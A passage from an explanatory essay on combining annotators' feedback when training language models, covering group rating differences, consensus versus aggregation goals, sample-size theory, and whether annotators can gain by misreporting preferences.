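| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | +44% | 59% |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity | +58% | 61% |

(The paper's abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness, but that is the figure for sensitivity.) Ratings of toxicity did not differ significantly by politics or ethnicity, and Germans did not differ significantly from Americans on any rating. The analysis tested 70 such differences, so a few would probably look significant by chance. The evidence is weakest for the political differences and much stronger for the gap between Black and White participants' ratings of sensitivity.

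A group can give higher ratings without having different preferences. If its members rated every response higher than everyone else did by the same amount, they would still prefer the same responses. This is again the problem that the zero point of a rating scale is arbitrary.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven base models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings, using equal numbers from the two groups in each comparison. They used GPT-4o-mini to score the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.4 points less toxic than those trained on men's. These gaps appeared only on the quality that the ratings covered.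 For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from those trained on men's.

So the choice of annotators affects the finished model, but these results don't show that some groups give better feedback. GPT-4o-mini scored every model by a single standard of emotional awareness, and the researchers checked its scoring against two experts on 50 responses. A model that had learned Black participants' standard would lose points wherever that standard differed from GPT-4o-mini's. Members of each group would have to rate the models themselves to show whether training on their own group's ratings served them better.

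The way Ali and colleagues merged the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every individual rating cut toxicity by about 24 points compared with the untrained model, while training on the majority's rating cut it by 16. That gap is more than twice the gap between men's and women's ratings. The smaller amount of data left by majority voting probably doesn't explain it, because averaging also leaves one label per response and cut toxicity by 23 points.

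### Where to draw the boundaries

Members of each demographic group in this study disagreed with one another, although both goals treat a group as having one view. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. It was 0.38 among both women and men. If women call a response toxic 50% of the time and men 45%, gender explains about 0.25% of the variation in verdicts.

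Both goals can fail when the groups are badly drawn. In the earlier case, 90% of users want harmlessness and 10% want humour, each with a threshold of 1. If trainers group people by opinion, the humour reward is at least 0.55 under both goals. But suppose they group people by region, and a large majority in both regions wants harmlessness. Each region's target set follows its majority, so both sets require harmlessness and neither requires humour. Any policy with a harmlessness reward of at least 1 is then perfect under both goals, even if it provides no humour.

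Conitzer and colleagues distinguish between forming groups before collecting feedback, for instance by country, and forming them afterwards from the feedback itself. Groups based on opinion suit consensus and aggregation better, because their members roughly agree, while members of a demographic group share no view. But a census counts demographic groups such as women and pensioners, not opinion groups such as people who like jokes, so trainers have no outside figure for the size of an opinion group and can't tell whether their sample contains too few of its members.

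Finding opinion groups also requires participants to have judged the same items. Polis can compare participants because they vote on many of the same statements, though its designers warn that different clustering choices give different results. Ali and colleagues' participants each rated five responses from a pool of about 1,760, so any two of them had roughly a 1.4% chance of having rated the same response. In PRISM, people wrote their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues found some clusters of near-identical prompts, such as questions about whether God exists, and people still disagreed about the replies.

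People belong to several groups at once. If the groups are women, conservatives and the over-60s, the aggregation formula counts an elderly conservative woman three times and a young liberal man not at all. Splitting people into non-overlapping combinations avoids this but soon leaves too few people in each one. If politics and ethnicity were unrelated among Ali and colleagues' participants, about 26 of them would be Black conservatives, and poll results for that group would have a margin of error of 19 points.

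Group labels depend on decisions by both researchers and participants. Ali and colleagues merged "rather conservative" with "conservative" to make the group large enough, and 32 participants declined to give their ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues let people describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, then had to sort the answers into categories for analysis. Many datasets have no labels, and Kim and colleagues showed that pairwise comparisons give only upper limits on each group's size.

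### How many verdicts are enough?

The margin of error above applies to one question, but a language model has to answer an unlimited number, most of which no annotator has seen. Qiu's *Representative Social Choice* (2024) treats this as a problem in statistical learning theory, the study of when a pattern in a sample will hold beyond it.

In his framework, each data point is a random person's opinion on a random issue. With yes-or-no issues, a candidate policy is a complete set of answers, and the trainer picks the one that agrees with the most sampled opinions. A policy may agree with the sample better than with the population, because the trainer chose it for fitting the sample. Qiu compares this to politicians who tailor their message to a few flagship issues. With probability $1-\delta$, every candidate's agreement with the sample is within $\varepsilon$ of its agreement with the population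 if the number of opinions is at least

$$\frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\,V\left(\log V + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $V$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the set of candidates is. It is the largest number of issues on which the candidates can produce every possible combination of answers. If the trainer can adjust only how much risk the model tolerates before it refuses, $V$ is 1. If the trainer can adjust this separately for each of ten topics, $V$ is 10, and the trainer needs more than ten times as many opinions. With enough opinions, the chosen policy is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best available.

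The result helps explain how a few thousand annotators could speak for millions of people, since the size of the population doesn't appear in the formula. But a trainer can't use it to decide how many annotators to hire, because the constant is unspecified and $V$ for a large neural network is so high that the formula would require far more data than anyone collects. The result also assumes a random sample of the population, and a platform's volunteers aren't one.

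The guarantee covers average agreement across the population, so a policy could contradict a group with 1% of the population on every issue and lose only one percentage point of average agreement. A trainer who wants the guarantee for each group has to meet the requirement within each group's data. For a group with 1% of the population, a purely random sample would have to be 100 times as large.

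Sampling does not avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem either. Qiu proves that with three or more outcomes per issue and no restriction on the candidates, no rule based on samples can simultaneously respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant alternatives and converge on an answer as the sample grows.

### Asking for more than you need

The discussion so far assumes honest annotators, but the consensus goal benefits groups that exaggerate their demands. In the two-group example, suppose the harmlessness group says it needs a reward of 1.3 instead of 1.

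| Stated thresholds (harmlessness, humour) | Consensus policy | Harmlessness group's true shortfall | Humour group's true shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1.3, 1) | (0.9, 0.6) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| (1.5, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1.3, 1.3) | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The stated demands now exceed the available total of 1.5 by 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the formula divides the excess equally. The harmlessness group therefore gains half of whatever it adds to its demand, until it has all it needs. If the humour group raises its demand by the same amount, the policy returns to where it started, but the measured distance from consensus more than doubles and the thresholds no longer show what the groups need.

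Aggregation with equal weights and $q = 1$ gives the same results. Weighting the groups by size changes who benefits. If the large group has a weight of 0.9 and the small group 0.1, the small group gains only 0.03 by adding 0.3 to its demand, while the large group can get everything it needs by adding less than 0.06.

A trainer could ignore the stated thresholds and maximise the lower of the two rewards, which gives each group 0.75. But then a group that would be content with 0.5 gets more than it needs, and the other group gets less than it could have. The groups can also misreport their preferences between responses, and the trainer can't ignore those reports.

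### What honesty costs

Changing the voting rule generally cannot stop voters from gaining by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved this in the 1970s, and the result is called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It applies to rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If voters may hold any ranking, and at least three alternatives can win under some combination of ballots, then the only rule under which no voter can ever do better by submitting a false ranking is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

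Relaxing a condition can remove the reason to lie. With two alternatives, majority rule gives nobody a reason to lie. It also helps if preferences have a simple shape, such as when each person wants the final score to be close to their own. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three such people rate a response at 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. If the trainer takes the average, the first person can report 0 and pull the score from 5 down to 4. If the trainer takes the median, the score is 6 either way. Picking a random person and adopting their favourite also gives nobody a reason to lie, but the result can be much worse than a compromise. Suppose ten people each value a different response at 1, the other nine people's favourites at 0, and one shared compromise at 0.9. The random rule gives an average utility of 0.1, while the compromise gives 0.9.

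Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply these ideas to training. A method is strategyproof if an annotator can never do better by lying than by being honest. They show that existing methods, including max-min training, are not strategyproof. In one of their examples, response A scores 0.5 on each of two qualities, while B scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. One annotator cares only about the first quality and the other only about the second, so A has the higher total utility, 1 compared with 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the second quality as much as they like the first, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins, which raises that annotator's utility from 0.5 to 0.75.

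They also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with $k$ annotators achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total welfare. Their own method is therefore only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each annotator values each quality, takes the median across annotators for each quality, and chooses the policy cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each annotator supplies more comparisons, provided the comparisons cover the full range of policies the trainer might choose.

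The method relies on the strong assumption that the trainer can set the average level of each quality independently of the others. In the two-group example, more harmlessness means less humour, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the kind of conflict that makes a compromise necessary. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If 80% of people slightly dislike a quality (a weight of −0.1) and 20% badly need it (a weight of 1), the average weight is 0.12 but the median is −0.1, so the method would remove the quality and the students who need the grant information would lose again.

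Payments can also make honesty worthwhile. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several schemes, many based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges people for the loss their reports cause others. In the example with A and B, the first annotator's lie causes the second a loss of 0.5, so the liar would pay 0.5 for a gain of 0.25. The mechanism maximises total satisfaction, so it doesn't serve a trainer who wants consensus or max-min. It also requires charging annotators, who normally expect to be paid, and it measures everyone's satisfaction in money, which favours people who can afford to pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues say payments are often impractical. They also describe a scheme by Hao and Duan that gives more weight over time to the most accurate annotator. That suits questions with a right answer, but not disagreements about what groups want, where no annotator is more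 accurate than the others.

### Has anyone caught annotators doing this?

The concern about manipulation is theoretical so far. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove theorems but report no experiments. Kim and colleagues simulate misreporting using film rankings from real people, who had no reason to lie. None of this work documents annotators misreporting their preferences to steer a language model.

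Ordinary annotators have little reason to answer strategically. They are paid by the task, seldom know how the trainer will combine their answers, and may never use the finished model. Carelessness is a more immediate problem. About a quarter of the people Ali and colleagues recruited were removed because they failed attention checks, finished too quickly or gave suspiciously uniform answers.

Conitzer and colleagues warn against relying on people's ignorance of the rules, and note that online voters may take part several times under different accounts. Both risks would grow if trainers adopted either goal openly. A fair process would presumably publish the formula and let each group's representatives state a threshold. The representatives would then have a reason to exaggerate and the information to do it well.
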